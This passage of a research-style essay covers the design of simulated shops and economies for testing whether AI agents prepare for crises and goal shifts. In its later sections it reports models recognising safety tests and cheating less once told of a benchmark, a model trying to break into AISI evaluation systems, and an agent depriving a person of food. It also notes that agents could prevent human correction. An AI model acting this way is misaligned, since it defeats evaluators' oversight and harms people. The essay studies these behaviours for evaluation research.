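The comparison with and without time is the most informative, because it shows that the standard algorithms could learn the task once they had the clock. But the changes were perfectly regular, and the prospective agent had experienced at least 20 of them before it began to plan. That agent resembles the shop agent that learns through training that the wholesaler always fails on day 40. A clock would not help against crises that start with the same probability every day. The forager also cannot carry food, so these experiments tested whether agents can learn when to move, not whether they build reserves.

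### Can a truly unforeseen shock reward foresight?

None of these models can represent the withdrawn coins unless the agent's list of modes differs from the designer's. Dekel and colleagues explain that in a standard model, the same states describe both how the world might be and how the agent thinks it might be, so the model cannot represent a possibility the agent has missed. Suppose the designer's world includes a mode in which the coins are worthless, but the agent considers only "steady" and "strained". When suppliers refuse its coins, its probabilities for those two modes will still add up to 100%. It may conclude that the wholesaler is strained and try to order more oil with the worthless coins.

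This suggests an argument that such shocks cannot reward foresight:

1. An agent shows foresight about a shock if it prepares because it expects that shock.
2. It cannot expect a kind of shock it has never thought of.
3. Whatever reserve it has when the shock comes, it must therefore hold for another reason, such as a different expected shock or a general habit of caution.
4. A reserve held for another reason helps only if it happens to suit the shock.
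5. Rewarding agents that come through such a shock therefore rewards general caution or luck.

For example, one shop agent might keep its wealth in oil and another in cash, without either having thought about what the council might do. The first does better if the council withdraws the coins, and the second does better if it fines shops for storing too much oil. The designer's choice of shock decides the winner, so the result can't be used to tell which agent looked further ahead. Training on thousands of episodes with withdrawn coins would favour agents that hold oil, but the event would then no longer be unforeseen.

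An agent can be cautious without having a particular event in mind. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who is choosing between investing in Haiti and buying an umbrella, and who has thought about rain but not about revolution. The investment returns 10 if there is no revolution and loses 100 if there is. In a model by the economist Ghirardato, the investor knows only that both results are possible and gives a weight α to the worse one, so investing is worth 10 − 110α. An umbrella is worth 5 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, so the investor should buy one whenever α is above about 4.5%. The weight measures pessimism and doesn't depend on anything about Haiti, so an equally pessimistic investor would also avoid a safe country whose possible outcomes looked the same.

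The argument is weaker for an agent that has been through many different surprises. Suppose that over 200 days it has met 10, including a flood, a fire inspection and a new rival, and no two were alike. It can reasonably expect another on about 5% of days, even though it doesn't know what kind. It can also work out that spare cash would have helped in seven cases and spare oil in three. If either reserve has the same costs and benefits as the extra crates, it is worth holding when it would help in more than about 65% of surprises, so the agent should hold cash but not oil.

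When an eleventh surprise comes and the cash helps, the agent did not foresee that event, but it had good evidence for expecting some problem that cash would probably solve, so it wasn't simply lucky. Premise 2 is true of the particular event, but step 3 overlooks that an agent can expect a broader class of events. Dekel and colleagues allow for this when they note that people may know they are unaware of some event without knowing which one.

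They also describe behaviour that such an expectation would explain. Following the economist David Kreps, they suggest looking at how much flexibility an agent wants to keep, a question that becomes central when goals can change. The shop agent might prefer a one-week contract with its wholesaler to a one-year one, because more things it hasn't thought of can happen in a year. An agent that gave all such events zero probability would see no advantage in the shorter contract.

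This kind of foresight is possible only if past surprises give some indication of what will help next time. In the shop with 10 surprises, the agent can learn the odds of needing cash even though it cannot learn the odds of any particular event. A designer who wants to reward general preparation should therefore use varied shocks with a common remedy. A single shock unlike any before it mostly tests whether the agent happened to hold the right thing.

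An agent that keeps a cash reserve might be worried about events it cannot name, or it might have a complete list of dangers and be cautious because it doesn't know their odds. The reserve alone would not show which. Dekel and colleagues knew of no thought experiment that clearly separated the two cases, and suspected that there might be no formal distinction. Researchers can more easily test whether experience caused the caution. They can give one agent a history of varied surprises and an otherwise identical agent an uneventful history, then compare how much cash each one keeps.

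## Goals that change while possessions remain

Cash helped the shop agent in seven of its ten surprises because the agent could exchange it for whatever was missing. This flexibility matters even more when the goal changes. A shock changes the transition function, so an order for oil may bring nothing. A goal shift changes only the reward, so the agent can still buy oil at the same price, but the oil it buys or already has in stock may no longer be useful.

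### Timber, iron or coins

Suppose an agent runs a workshop. Its next order will be for a chair with probability q and for a lock otherwise. Before the order arrives, the agent can acquire either timber, iron or coins. Timber is worth 10 if the order is for a chair, iron is worth 10 if it is for a lock, and each is worth nothing otherwise. Coins can buy either material after the order arrives, but the dealer's margin reduces their value to 8.

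| Held overnight | Chair ordered | Lock ordered | Average | Average if the market closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | 10 | 0 | 10q | 10q |
| Iron | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − q) | 10(1 − q) |
| Coins | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Coins are a better reserve than timber when 10q is below 8, and better than iron when 10(1 − q) is below 8. They are therefore the best reserve when q, the chance of a chair, is between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, one order is likely enough that the agent does better to buy the material for it now.

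A shock that closes the market reverses this, because coins then buy nothing, while a material chosen at random is still worth 5 on average. If the market closes with probability c, coins are worth 8(1 − c) on average. At even odds between chair and lock, coins are worth more than either material until c reaches 37.5%, but if the chance of a chair is 70%, timber is worth more once c passes 12.5%. An agent with many coins may have prepared well for a new goal and badly for a shock, so its total wealth is a poor measure of what it is ready for.

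An agent that can afford two purchases could hold both timber and iron and earn 10 in every case. If the market never closes, the second purchase is better than holding coins only if it costs less than 2. If the market closes a quarter of the time, the second purchase is worth up to 4.

All this assumes that the agent values filling the next order, whatever it is. An agent trained on total return does, because the return includes rewards from before and after the shift. A language-model agent told only to make as many chairs as possible may not. Locks don't count toward that goal, so the agent should spend all its coins on timber tonight even if it is certain that locks will replace chairs tomorrow. Having no coins left would then be a result of the instruction rather than a lack of foresight. A designer can avoid this with an instruction that covers both periods, such as filling whatever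 orders arrive.

### Choosing a menu before knowing what one will want

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) gave the standard account of why someone would value keeping options open. A person chooses a menu now and one item from it later. If they already know what they will want, a menu is as good as its best item, so a menu of steak and salad cannot be better than both steak alone and salad alone. Someone who strictly prefers the menu with both to either one alone behaves as if they are uncertain about their future taste.

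Besides a consistent ranking of menus, Kreps needed two conditions. The first is that adding items never makes a menu worse. The second concerns unions of menus: if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger version of that menu brings none either. An agent that sees no point in adding warped timber to good timber should see no point in adding it to good timber and iron. Under these conditions, the value of a menu x can take the form

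$$V(x) = \sum_{s} \max_{b \in x} U(b, s).$$

Each subjective state s is a possible future taste, and U(b, s) is the value of item b under that taste. The person expects to pick the best item on the menu in each state, so the menu's value is the sum of the values of those best items. In the workshop with even odds, timber contributes 5 in the chair state and iron contributes 5 in the lock state. A menu with only one of them is worth 5, and a menu with both is worth 10. A purse of coins is equivalent to the menu with both, minus a charge of 2 for delaying the choice, so it is worth 8.

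Nobody has to give the agent a list of states, because the theorist derives them from its choices. That made the theory attractive as a model of unforeseen events, but Kreps's states are not unique. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with an agent that simply prefers longer menus. Suppose it ranks menus of timber, iron and cloth in this way. Two quite different sets of expectations would explain its ranking:

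- Each of three possible orders needs exactly one material, worth 2, and the other two are useless.
- Each order has a best material worth 2, a second-best worth 1 and a useless one. Cloth is second-best for the timber order, timber for the iron order and iron for the cloth order.

The first assigns values of 2, 4 and 6 to menus of one, two and three materials, and the second assigns 3, 5 and 6. Both rank menus with more materials higher, so no choice among these menus can distinguish them.

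Dekel and colleagues solved this by adding lotteries to the menus. In the workshop, a lottery could be a sealed crate that the agent can open only after choosing it. Suppose the menu contains timber and a crate that is equally likely to hold iron or cloth, and the agent can pay to add a second crate that is equally likely to hold timber or iron. If every order needs exactly one material, the second crate is never better than the best option already on the menu. If timber is second-best for the iron order, the second crate is worth 1.5 when that order comes, while timber and the first crate are each worth 1. An agent that pays for the second crate therefore cannot believe that every order needs exactly one material.

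With such menus, the set of subjective states is essentially unique if each future taste ranks lotteries by their average utility. This makes agents comparable, because an agent that expects more uncertainty must have a larger set of states.

Menu choices don't reveal the probabilities of those states, only the product of probability and value. A chair order with a 50% chance and a value of 10 adds 5 to a menu's value, and so does one with a 25% chance and a value of 20. An agent that keeps timber available may therefore think a chair order is likely, or unlikely but very valuable. Dekel and colleagues sketch a remedy that uses money and assumes money is worth the same to the agent in every state. A designer has an advantage over an economist here because the designer sets the rewards, but a language-model agent may not value outcomes in proportion to the designer's points.

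They also drop the condition that more options never hurt. A person might remove cake from tomorrow's menu to avoid temptation, in which case the state of craving cake has a negative weight. Similarly, an agent committed to chairs that expects its designer to switch it to locks might get rid of its coins because they would serve the new goal. Flexibility is valuable to an agent only if it accepts the goals it may have later.

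### Rewarding an agent for staying able to do other tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned a similar idea into a training reward. Their concern was damage rather than saving. A robot that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way if its reward does not mention vases. They reasoned that a broken vase matters because someone may later want the robot to put flowers in it. So they added a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

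$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

Each future task i is to reach a particular state of the world, and F gives every such state the same probability. $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to get there from s. A task the agent can finish quickly adds almost 1 to the sum before weighting, and one that has become impossible adds 0. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. β sets how much future tasks matter, and the experimenters chose the largest β that still let the agent finish its current task.

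The extra reward created a new problem, called interference. In one gridworld (a small world made of squares), a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a person who will eat it. No future task can involve the sushi once it has been eaten, so the agent took a detour to push the dish off the belt. This is close to the behaviour that worries people about resource gathering, since the agent deprived someone of food in case it needed the dish later.

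Krakovna and colleagues responded by adding a baseline, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable under the baseline. In a world without chance events, $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$ becomes $\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}$, where s′ is the state the world would have reached by now under the baseline. The agent earns nothing for saving the sushi, because the person would have eaten it by default. They proved that when the world has no chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere.

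The reversibility reward is an older method that rewards an agent for staying able to return to its starting state. Agents that computed the extra reward exactly committed the following average numbers of unwanted acts per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box pushed into corner | Boxes stuck (two-coin puzzle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
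| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reversibility failed in the last two worlds because the task required something irreversible, such as collecting a coin that then disappears. After that, the agent had no extra reward left to lose. An approximate version that used a neural network, meant for larger worlds, was less reliable. With a baseline, it took the sushi in 5% of episodes instead of 64%, but it still broke the vase in 12%.

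The baseline also removes any reward for building a reserve. Suppose an agent could finish some future task in 2 steps if it stocked up and in 10 if it did nothing. With γ = 0.9, the original formula gives it 0.81 for stocking up and 0.35 for doing nothing. With the baseline, it gets 0.35 either way. The method protects what the agent would have had anyway, so it discourages waste but gives no reason to save. The future tasks in these experiments never took place. The agent only simulated them to calculate its reward, so the designer rewarded readiness directly instead of letting the agent find out that readiness is useful.

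### When the goal arrives later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied an agent that really does learn its goal later. They compare it to an empty restaurant, which has to get ready before anyone orders. At each step there is a chance p that the designer reveals the true reward. Until then, the best policy is the one that would be optimal for the reward

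$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)],$$

with future steps discounted by (1 − p)γ. The first term is the reward that the present state brings on average across the possible goals. The second is the average value of being in that state when the goal becomes known. Krakovna and colleagues' original formula is roughly the special case in which every goal is to reach one particular state and all are equally likely.

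The formula shows how much present income an agent should give up for flexibility. Suppose timber on display earns the workshop 0.5 a day until an order comes, and is worth 5 on average from then on. Coins earn nothing before the order but are worth 8 after it. If p is the daily chance of an order, coins are better when 8p is greater than 0.5(1 − p) + 5p, which is true when p is above about 14%.

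Turner and colleagues tested an existing method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. They let the penalised agent act for 10 steps, revealed a new goal, and compared its total score with that of an agent trained only on the original task. In a world with a box that could get stuck in a corner, the penalised agent did better for 780 of 1,000 random goals. In a world with a person walking in the way, it did better for only 493, and they don't explain the difference. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so the method does not reward building a reserve either.

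They also warn that in any world that rewards readiness, an agent that lives alongside people might protect its ability to achieve many goals by preventing them from correcting it. The second term in their formula depends on this ability, which is central to Turner's theorems on power-seeking. The model excludes such interference by assuming that the designer always reveals the goal, whatever the agent has done.

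In *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), the extra reward depends on what others in the world will be able to do, rather than only on the agent's own future tasks. The paper's crafting world has shared tools and a single key to the factory. An agent that keeps a tool stays ready for another job but delays everyone else who needs it. In a workshop with only one agent, hoarding would look like harmless caution because no one else would be waiting for the tool.

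### A portfolio that outlasts its purpose

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated investment fund in which language-model agents face changing goals. The agent buys and sells shares each quarter. In the goal-switching version, it pursues profit until the fund reaches a target, then has to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owns. The portfolio carries over, and the researchers ensured that more than 95% of it was in shares suited to the first goal when the goal changed.

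The agents did worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost no unsuitable shares after the switch, but the longer the first phase lasted, the more of its old shares it kept. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched almost completely after 64.

This world has the right structure for a goal shift, but it cannot reward preparation. The prompt describes both goals and the switching condition at the outset. It also includes an instruction to use the whole budget, and the scoring penalizes saved cash as a departure from the goal. The agent can also easily correct a wrong portfolio by selling its old shares and buying suitable ones. Suppose the agent in the workshop could likewise swap the wrong material for the right one and still earn v. At even odds, timber would then be worth 5 + v/2.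 Coins would be the better reserve only if v were below 6, so keeping possessions flexible helps only when converting them loses enough value.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same fund with newer models. The models pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers edited the original prompt without notice to demand low emissions and continued the run for 10 more quarters. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, either because they did not detect the edit or because they followed their earlier behaviour despite it. Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched.

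In another test, models took over a run in which the weaker GPT-4o mini had failed to switch properly. After a first phase of 32 quarters, most recognised the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old shares. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within 10 quarters. An agent can understand a new goal without reconsidering what it already owns. A reserve may therefore go unused after a goal shift even if it is large enough, and a designer using the fork test would then wrongly conclude that it had no value.

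The grid game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) has almost the opposite design. The weather changes every 25 steps and the agent's movements can become less reliable partway through, but the goal is always to collect three key fragments and leave by the door. Agents spend energy on looking around and examining tiles, and their actions fail more often when energy is low. Energy would be useful for almost any task on the grid, as coins are in the workshop. If the designer replaced the key fragments with another target halfway through and left the energy count unchanged, the game would contain both shocks and a goal shift, and an agent could prepare for either by saving energy.

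## Making crises real without announcing them

An agent in that grid game would save energy for a new target only if something led it to expect one. Designers of such worlds have to decide how much to reveal to the agent.

### Five degrees of disclosure

Suppose crises start on 5% of days in the lamp-oil shop. The designer could give the agent any of the following to go on.

| What the agent has | Example | What a suitable reserve would show |
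|---|---|---|
| Date and size | "On day 40 the wholesaler closes and customers want 60 crates." | It can follow a plan and do the arithmetic |
| The fact that crises happen | "Wholesalers here sometimes close without notice." | It can turn a stated risk into a quantity |
| Warning signs | Deliveries often run late before a closure | It notices the signs and works out what they predict |
| Past crises only | The wholesaler closed on day 12 | It can estimate a rate from experience |
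| Nothing | No crisis has happened yet | It was cautious before it arrived |

Even an agent that knows a crisis will come on day 40 has to prepare at the right time. If it buys 50 extra crates on the first evening, it pays 1,900 to hold them until the crisis and avoids a loss of only 1,500. It should wait until the evening of day 39 to buy them.

An agent that knows only that closures happen has to estimate their probability itself. The size of its reserve then suggests whether its estimate is above or below 3.2%, the probability at which the extra crates break even. But it may also buy more simply because it read about closures in the prompt.

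Warning signs give researchers more to observe because the right reserve changes from day to day. With the strained wholesaler described earlier, an agent should buy the extra crates after a late delivery and use them up after two on-time deliveries. An agent that always holds 60 crates is ignoring the signs.

Past crises can justify keeping a reserve even when there is no sign of another. For the earlier agent that had to learn a new wholesaler's odds, the chance of a crisis tomorrow is (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k crises in n days. After a single crisis, the reserve stays worthwhile until day 60, when that chance falls to 1 in 31.

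Researchers learn most by running the same simulated shop several times, varying how much they tell the agent about the coming crisis. An agent that prepares when it knows the date, but not when late deliveries are the only warning, can evidently plan, so it must have trouble reading the signs or acting on them. If it fails even when it knows the date, researchers can't tell from its empty shelves in the other versions whether it expected the crisis.

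### A trading year with a hidden calendar

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a much larger shop with a hidden calendar. The agent starts 2026 with ¥100,000 and can run up to four online stores at once for 365 simulated days. It has 18 tools for tasks such as researching products, bargaining with suppliers, setting prices and shipping orders. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year. Hoarding is expensive because unsold stock adds nothing to the score and storage charges rise with the stock's age, reaching nine times the initial rate after 180 days.

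The calendar contains ten market events and eight promotions, all on fixed dates. These four events give an idea of the range.

| Event | Dates | Main changes in demand | Delivery times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter storm | 15–18 January | Food ×2, sports goods ×0.2 | ×2.5 |
| Logistics hub shutdown | 20–24 May | None | ×5 |
| Summer heatwave | 5–11 July | Appliances ×3, sports goods ×0.3 | ×2 for appliances |
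| Economic downturn news | 5–11 October | Food ×1.3, appliances ×0.5 | No change |

Five of the ten events both raise demand for certain goods and slow their delivery, much like a crisis in the oil shop. A store can sell only what is on its shelves, and the agent gets no message about sales it missed. Delays affect only orders placed during the event, so goods already on their way arrive on time.

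The agent learns of an event on the day it begins. About a week before a promotion, the agent learns its name but not its dates or size, and it learns the size only by joining. The year's first sale has already started when its announcement arrives.

Suppliers leave for good after a hidden number of completed orders, between 10 and 20. If each number is equally likely, the chance that an order will be the supplier's last rises from 1 in 11 at the tenth order to 1 in 6 at the fifteenth. The agent's own orders cause this change, so it isn't a shock in the strict sense. An agent can prepare for it by finding a second supplier.

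Fan and colleagues conclude that an agent can position stock for a promotion but never for an event, because events come without notice. That is true of any particular event, but by mid-September five events have slowed deliveries, about one every 50 days. An agent that remembers them has a reason to keep some spare stock, which would help when a typhoon arrives on 15 September.

### What the 18 models did

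Fan and colleagues ran each of 18 language models through the year five times. The table shows the five models that earned the most and the three that finished with less money than they started with.

| Model | Mean final assets | Standard deviation | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | ¥314,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | ¥188,000 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | ¥616,000 | 2 of 5 |
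| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | ¥231,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | ¥111,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | ¥70,000 | ¥14,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | ¥47,000 | ¥28,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | ¥11,000 | 4 of 5 |

Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. No model was best at everything. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers, while Claude Opus 4.7 was best at avoiding them but ranked in the middle on earnings.

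Neither the main results nor the appendices report whether agents prepared for events by building up stock or cash. Three findings are related, but none shows whether agents did this.

Three models kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two highest earners held the least cash on average of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. A growing business can earn more by spending its cash on stock, so holding less may have been the better choice. But the models also differ in how well they trade, and this comparison can't separate the effect of trading skill from that of caution.

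Fan and colleagues also found that models that joined more promotions ended with more money, and inferred that ignoring events does not explain poor results. But promotions are voluntary and come with some notice, so joining them is weak evidence of readiness for a typhoon.

Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, during the winter storm, but the storm had little to do with it. An agent goes bankrupt only after ten consecutive days overdrawn, so both had run out of money several days before the storm began. The first sales revenue takes at least two weeks to arrive in this world, and both agents had spent everything before then, so they needed a reserve for ordinary trading.

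Agents may also have forgotten earlier events. When the transcript passes 120,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process), the software deletes the oldest exchanges. The agent can save up to 20 notes, but the models used only 2.1% of their tool calls for notes. An agent that saved no note about January's storm may have had no record of it by September. There are also signs of weak learning in how models reordered items from honest suppliers. Relative to the best price they had already won, 16 of the 18 models overpaid by more than they would have if their prices had come in random order.

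A fork test of the food stock on 14 September could determine whether the stock mattered in the typhoon. This world suits the test well because demand and suppliers' pricing repeat exactly if the agent repeats its actions.

### Drawing crises from a seed

All 90 runs used the same calendar and the same seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws. Five runs of a model therefore show how much its behaviour varies, but not how much its results depend on a calendar that happens to suit it. For example, a model that tends to sell food would benefit from the same storms in every run.

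In the oil shop at p = 5%, holding 50 extra crates for 60 days gains 1,650 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600 because some episodes have more crises than others. Researchers would therefore need about ten crisis calendars for the average gain to reach twice its standard error.

Nobody wants to write ten calendars by hand. In procedural generation, a program draws them instead. A generator for the oil shop could work like this:

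1. Draw the daily chance of a crisis for this episode, such as 1%, 5% or 10%.
2. Use that chance to draw the starting dates, leaving free the last eight days, when the shop has little to lose from bankruptcy.
3. For each crisis, draw its type (a closed wholesaler, a jump in demand or both), its severity (how many crates customers want) and its duration.
4. Run the episode with the best available planner, which knows the whole schedule. If even the planner goes bankrupt, redraw the severity and duration of the crisis responsible.
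5. Run it again with a policy that never holds a reserve, and record how much worse that policy does.
6. Store the schedule where the agent cannot reach it. Publish some seeds for practice and keep the others secret for scoring.

Step 5 identifies crises that are described in the data but never take effect in the simulation. For example, E-Commerce Bench's data include a price rise for November's raw-material shortage, but the program never applies it, so an agent that bought early to avoid the higher prices would have gained nothing.

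The program should draw the whole schedule before the episode starts, so that the agent's actions cannot alter it. Fan and colleagues do something similar in their demand model, where the small random draws depend on the product and the date but not on the order of the agent's actions.

*EcoGym* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) uses related methods to prepare tasks rather than crises. One of its three simulated economies offers freelance jobs adapted from existing test questions. The team changed the numbers in quantitative questions so that models could not answer from memory, and had a language model check that each job was solvable before adding it. Running a planner through a crisis gives firmer evidence than a language model's judgment, which can be wrong, because a planner that survives proves that survival is possible.

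Rejecting impossible crises can change how large a reserve the agent should hold. Suppose crises start on 5% of days, and customers in a crisis are equally likely to want 30, 60 or 90 crates. The shop needs its 31st to 60th crates in two crises out of three, or on 3.3% of days, which is just above break-even. The agent should therefore hold 60 crates and accept a shortage in the worst crises. Now suppose the generator rejects every 90-crate crisis and redraws it as one of the other two. The shop then needs those crates on only 2.5% of days, and the best stock falls to 30. A designer who calculated the right reserve before filtering would wrongly mark an agent that holds 30 crates as unprepared.

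### Fixed calendars and later models

A fixed calendar makes results easy to reproduce, but this calendar and the code are both public. A later model's training data may include the typhoon's date, 15 September, and its size, so the model could use them even if the prompt leaves them out. An agent trained repeatedly on the same calendar could also learn when the shocks come and how large they are.

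If the designer publishes the generator but keeps the scoring seeds secret, a model can memorise the odds of a crisis but not the dates. If the designer also draws a new rate for each episode, as in step 1, a model that has memorised the possible daily chances, say 1%, 5% and 10%, still has to work out which one applies.

Researchers can keep seeds secret and still let others check the results. They can run every model on the same secret schedules, publish those schedules when they retire them, and use new ones for the next round. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of the seeds in advance, so others can later verify that nobody replaced them. However, outsiders cannot repeat the scored runs until researchers release the old seeds.

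### Other leaks

Hiding the dates does not help if something else in the world gives the crisis away.

| Leak | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | "Keep the shop going whatever happens." | Use one neutral prompt in worlds with and without crises |
| Items with a single use | Sandbags on the price list | Use goods that also have everyday uses, or add decoys |
| Tool descriptions | A tool named "check for supplier closures" | Offer general tools, such as one that reads all messages |
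| Memorised history | A pandemic that begins in early 2020 | Invent names, move dates and reorder events |
| Suspicion of a test | The agent remarks that the shop looks like a benchmark | Make the world more realistic, and measure what suspicion changes |

Designers can look for the first three leaks before any agent plays. They can show a separate model the prompt, the tools and the price list, ask it for the chance of a flood, then remove one feature at a time and ask again. If its estimate falls from 40% to 15% when they remove the sandbags, the sandbags are a leak.

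Memorised history is harder to remove. Fan and colleagues gave their promotions fictional names so that models could not recognise Singles' Day, China's largest shopping festival, and set prices from memory. But they kept the real platform's holiday calendar, and their longest sale still runs through 11 November, the date of Singles' Day. A model that knows Chinese retail could expect a rush then, whatever the sale is called. Moving the dates would hide more, and the finance simulation EnterpriseArena disguises its dates for this reason.

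Some leaks are accidental. In every product category of E-Commerce Bench, honest suppliers have lower numbers in their email addresses than fraudulent ones, so an agent could have avoided fraud by sorting the addresses. Fan and colleagues discovered this pattern. Apparently no model exploited it, since fraudulent suppliers made up close to their normal share of the suppliers each model contacted. A similar pattern could also reveal which wholesalers will close.

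A capable agent might also go looking for the schedule. In one cybersecurity test at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a setup error made the task impossible. The model then ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The hidden schedule should therefore sit on a separate machine that sends the agent only each day's results.

### When the agent suspects a test

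An agent that thinks it is in a test may prepare for what it expects a tester to do. Reading the agent's reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to spot this. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests of models indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they anticipated. Researchers therefore cannot conclude that an agent doesn't suspect a test just because it never mentions one.

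An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can affect its behaviour without appearing in its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

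The ability to recognise tests has also spread. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. The findings came from the lab Neo Research. Constantin (2026) lists Kimi K2.6 among the other models that could recognise a test in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

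An agent that suspects it is being tested could keep either a smaller or a larger reserve in the oil shop. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a model may act more cooperative than it otherwise would if it infers that it must appear safe to be released. Such an agent might keep little in its stockroom because a large reserve looks like power-seeking. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes Google DeepMind researchers who found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised an artificial scenario. Its behaviour depended on what it thought the scenario was for, and it acted less ethically when it took the scenario for a puzzle. An agent that sees the shop as a puzzle may fill the stockroom because it assumes there is a catch.

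One remedy is to make the simulation more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell from records of real use. But the study lists test awareness among its limitations, and newer models may be better at spotting the difference. A simulated year of trading is also harder to disguise than an ordinary office task, because the clock jumps to the next morning whenever the agent asks.

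When disguise fails, researchers can still measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong author peralice added one sentence to the start of a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the chart covers only one environment.

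Researchers could add the same sentence to half of the oil shop's runs. If the average reserve changes, beliefs about testing affect it, and researchers shouldn't treat its size as a measure of only what the agent expects from the wholesaler. If the average doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have suspected a test in both halves.

### Does a spare resource give away its own use?

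Some hints of a coming crisis seem impossible to remove. A designer who wants agents to prepare must give them something to prepare with, and an agent may reason that a simulated shop has a cellar for a reason. On this view, a full cellar shows only that the agent guessed the designer's intention.

The usual way to keep features of the world from giving away a crisis is to add decoys and crisis-free runs. Suppose half of all shops have crises, and every one of those has a cellar. If no calm shop has a cellar, an agent that sees one can be certain of a crisis. If a quarter of calm shops have one, seeing a cellar raises the probability of a crisis from 50% to 80%. If all calm shops have one, the probability stays at 50%.

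But the calm shops weaken the hint only for an agent that knows how common cellars are. An agent trained in many shops can learn this, but a language-model agent that meets a single shop will rely on what it believes about designers in general. The calm shops still let researchers measure the hint's effect on that agent, because any reserve it builds in a calm shop with a cellar cannot be a response to signs of a crisis.

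Decoys within the same shop can help even on a first visit. Suppose the price list includes odd items that cost 5 each, and one of them will save 40 in a coming crisis. If there is only one odd item, the agent should buy it, but if there are ten equally plausible ones, each has a 10% chance of being useful and is worth only 4 on average. The agent then gains nothing by assuming that every item is there for a reason.

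Adding calm episodes may remove the reason to prepare unless the designer also makes crises more frequent in the other episodes. If crises start on 5% of days in some episodes and never in the others, an agent that cannot tell them apart should hold the extra crates on the first day only if fewer than about 35% of episodes are calm. If half are calm, holding the crates is justified only if crises start on more than 6.5% of days in the rest.

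The objection applies most strongly to items that are useful only in a disaster. Cash and ordinary stock reveal much less about a coming crisis, since every shop needs them. None of E-Commerce Bench's 18 tools is only for emergencies, and agents prepare by holding more of what they already trade.

The objection is also weaker against a change in the reserve than against its size. Suppose an agent keeps 20 extra crates in every shop, but raises this to 50 after a late delivery. The presence of a stockroom might explain the 20, but not the increase. A sceptic could answer that the late delivery is itself a hint, because designers don't make deliveries late for nothing. Researchers can test this by building shops where late deliveries are common and unrelated to closures. An agent learning about the wholesaler should stop buying extra after enough false alarms, while one guessing at the designer's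 plans has no reason to stop.

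## What agents can learn from rare shocks

Late deliveries come often enough for an agent to learn from them within a single shop, but crises may not. In the oil shop at p = 5%, 50 extra crates cost 50 on about 19 days out of 20 and save 1,500 on the other. If the agent judges each purchase by the next day's result, buying extra will usually look like a mistake.

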